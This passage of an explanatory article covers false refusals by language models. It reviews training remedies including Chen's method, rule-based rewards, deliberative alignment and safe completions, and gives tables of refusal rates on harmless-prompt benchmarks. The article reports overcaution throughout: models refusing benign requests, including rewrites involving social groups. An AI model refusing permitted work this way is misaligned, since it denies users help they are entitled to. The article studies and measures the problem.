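Chen's later comparison suggests this matters. Borderline prompts made up a fifth of its data for ordinary fine-tuning. Across four models, training with DCR led to fewer answers to harmless prompts than ordinary fine-tuning in 12 of 20 comparisons, and to lower scores in all eight safety comparisons. Chen's models had already been through safety training, while Lu and colleagues started from models that had not, so DCR may work better at an earlier stage. Chen's full method, which combines gradient projection with a contrastive loss, beat ordinary fine-tuning on harmless prompts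 in all 20 comparisons, with almost no loss of safety.

### What developers use instead

OpenAI has published several methods for changing how a model handles risky prompts. Its rule-based rewards, from 2024, use a grader model to check each answer for specific features, such as whether it apologizes or lectures the user. The rules also specify which kinds of request the model should answer, so refusing a harmless one lowers the reward. In deliberative alignment, also from 2024, a model learns the text of a safety policy and reasons about it before answering.

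Reasoning before answering isn't enough to weaken a shortcut without suitable training data, although it should help by letting the model work out what the user wants before it decides. Wu and colleagues tested an earlier method called RATIONAL, which trains models to reason about safety before they respond. It raised Qwen2.5 7B's false refusals on OR-Bench from 25.7% to 87.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 30.9% to 52.7%. The model in *DeShortcut-Align* that reached a false refusal rate of 74.3% also reasoned before answering.

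OpenAI introduced safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025 to replace the choice between refusing and complying. The reward depends on whether the answer itself breaks the safety policy and, if it does not, on how helpful it is. Instructions for inflating a balloon are therefore safe even if the question said "blow up". For a question with both harmless and harmful uses, the model can earn reward by giving general information and leaving out the dangerous details.

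Safe-completion training leaves less for the classifier methods to correct, because it doesn't require a label for whether a prompt calls for refusal, which is what a shortcut-only model predicts. The reward that Chen and colleagues use in Beacon is an intermediate case, because it scores the answer but its formula still depends on whether the prompt is harmful. Either kind of reward can make the model rely on triggers again if the grader has learned to give low scores to answers that mention weapons.

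Changing the answers can also make false refusals worse. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) identified the training examples with the most influence on refusals and rewrote their answers instead of reweighting the examples. This made OLMo2-7B, an open model, refuse more harmful prompts, but the model did noticeably worse on XSTest, which tests for false refusals.

### How much of the problem is left

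Interest may also be low because false refusals have become less common without any of the classifier methods. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that three open chat models failed to answer in Chen's tests, before any remedy was applied.

| Test | Llama 2 7B (2023) | Gemma 7B (2024) | Qwen3 8B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 20.0% | 30.2% | 4.0% |
| OKTest | 24.0% | 36.0% | 4.0% |
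| CoCoNot | 28.0% | 23.5% | 6.1% |
| PHTest | 45.0% | 14.0% | 7.0% |
| OR-Bench, hard set | 73.5% | 37.8% | 15.6% |

Leading commercial models also refuse few of the prompts in the classic tests, as Jordan found, but some still do poorly on specialist subjects such as biology research.

False refusals are also a problem with text about identity groups, at least for older models. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often nine models refused requests to rewrite hateful text without the hate. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, refused 3.7% of requests from one dataset but 32.5% from another, where explicit names of social groups are much more common.

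There is little room for improvement on the easier tests. Averaged over the five tests in the table, Qwen3 8B failed to answer 7.3% of harmless prompts before any remedy, 6.2% after ordinary fine-tuning with borderline prompts, and 4.7% with Chen's full method. On the hard set of OR-Bench, none of the six remedies Chen compared brought the rate below 13.7%. People might disagree about some of those prompts.
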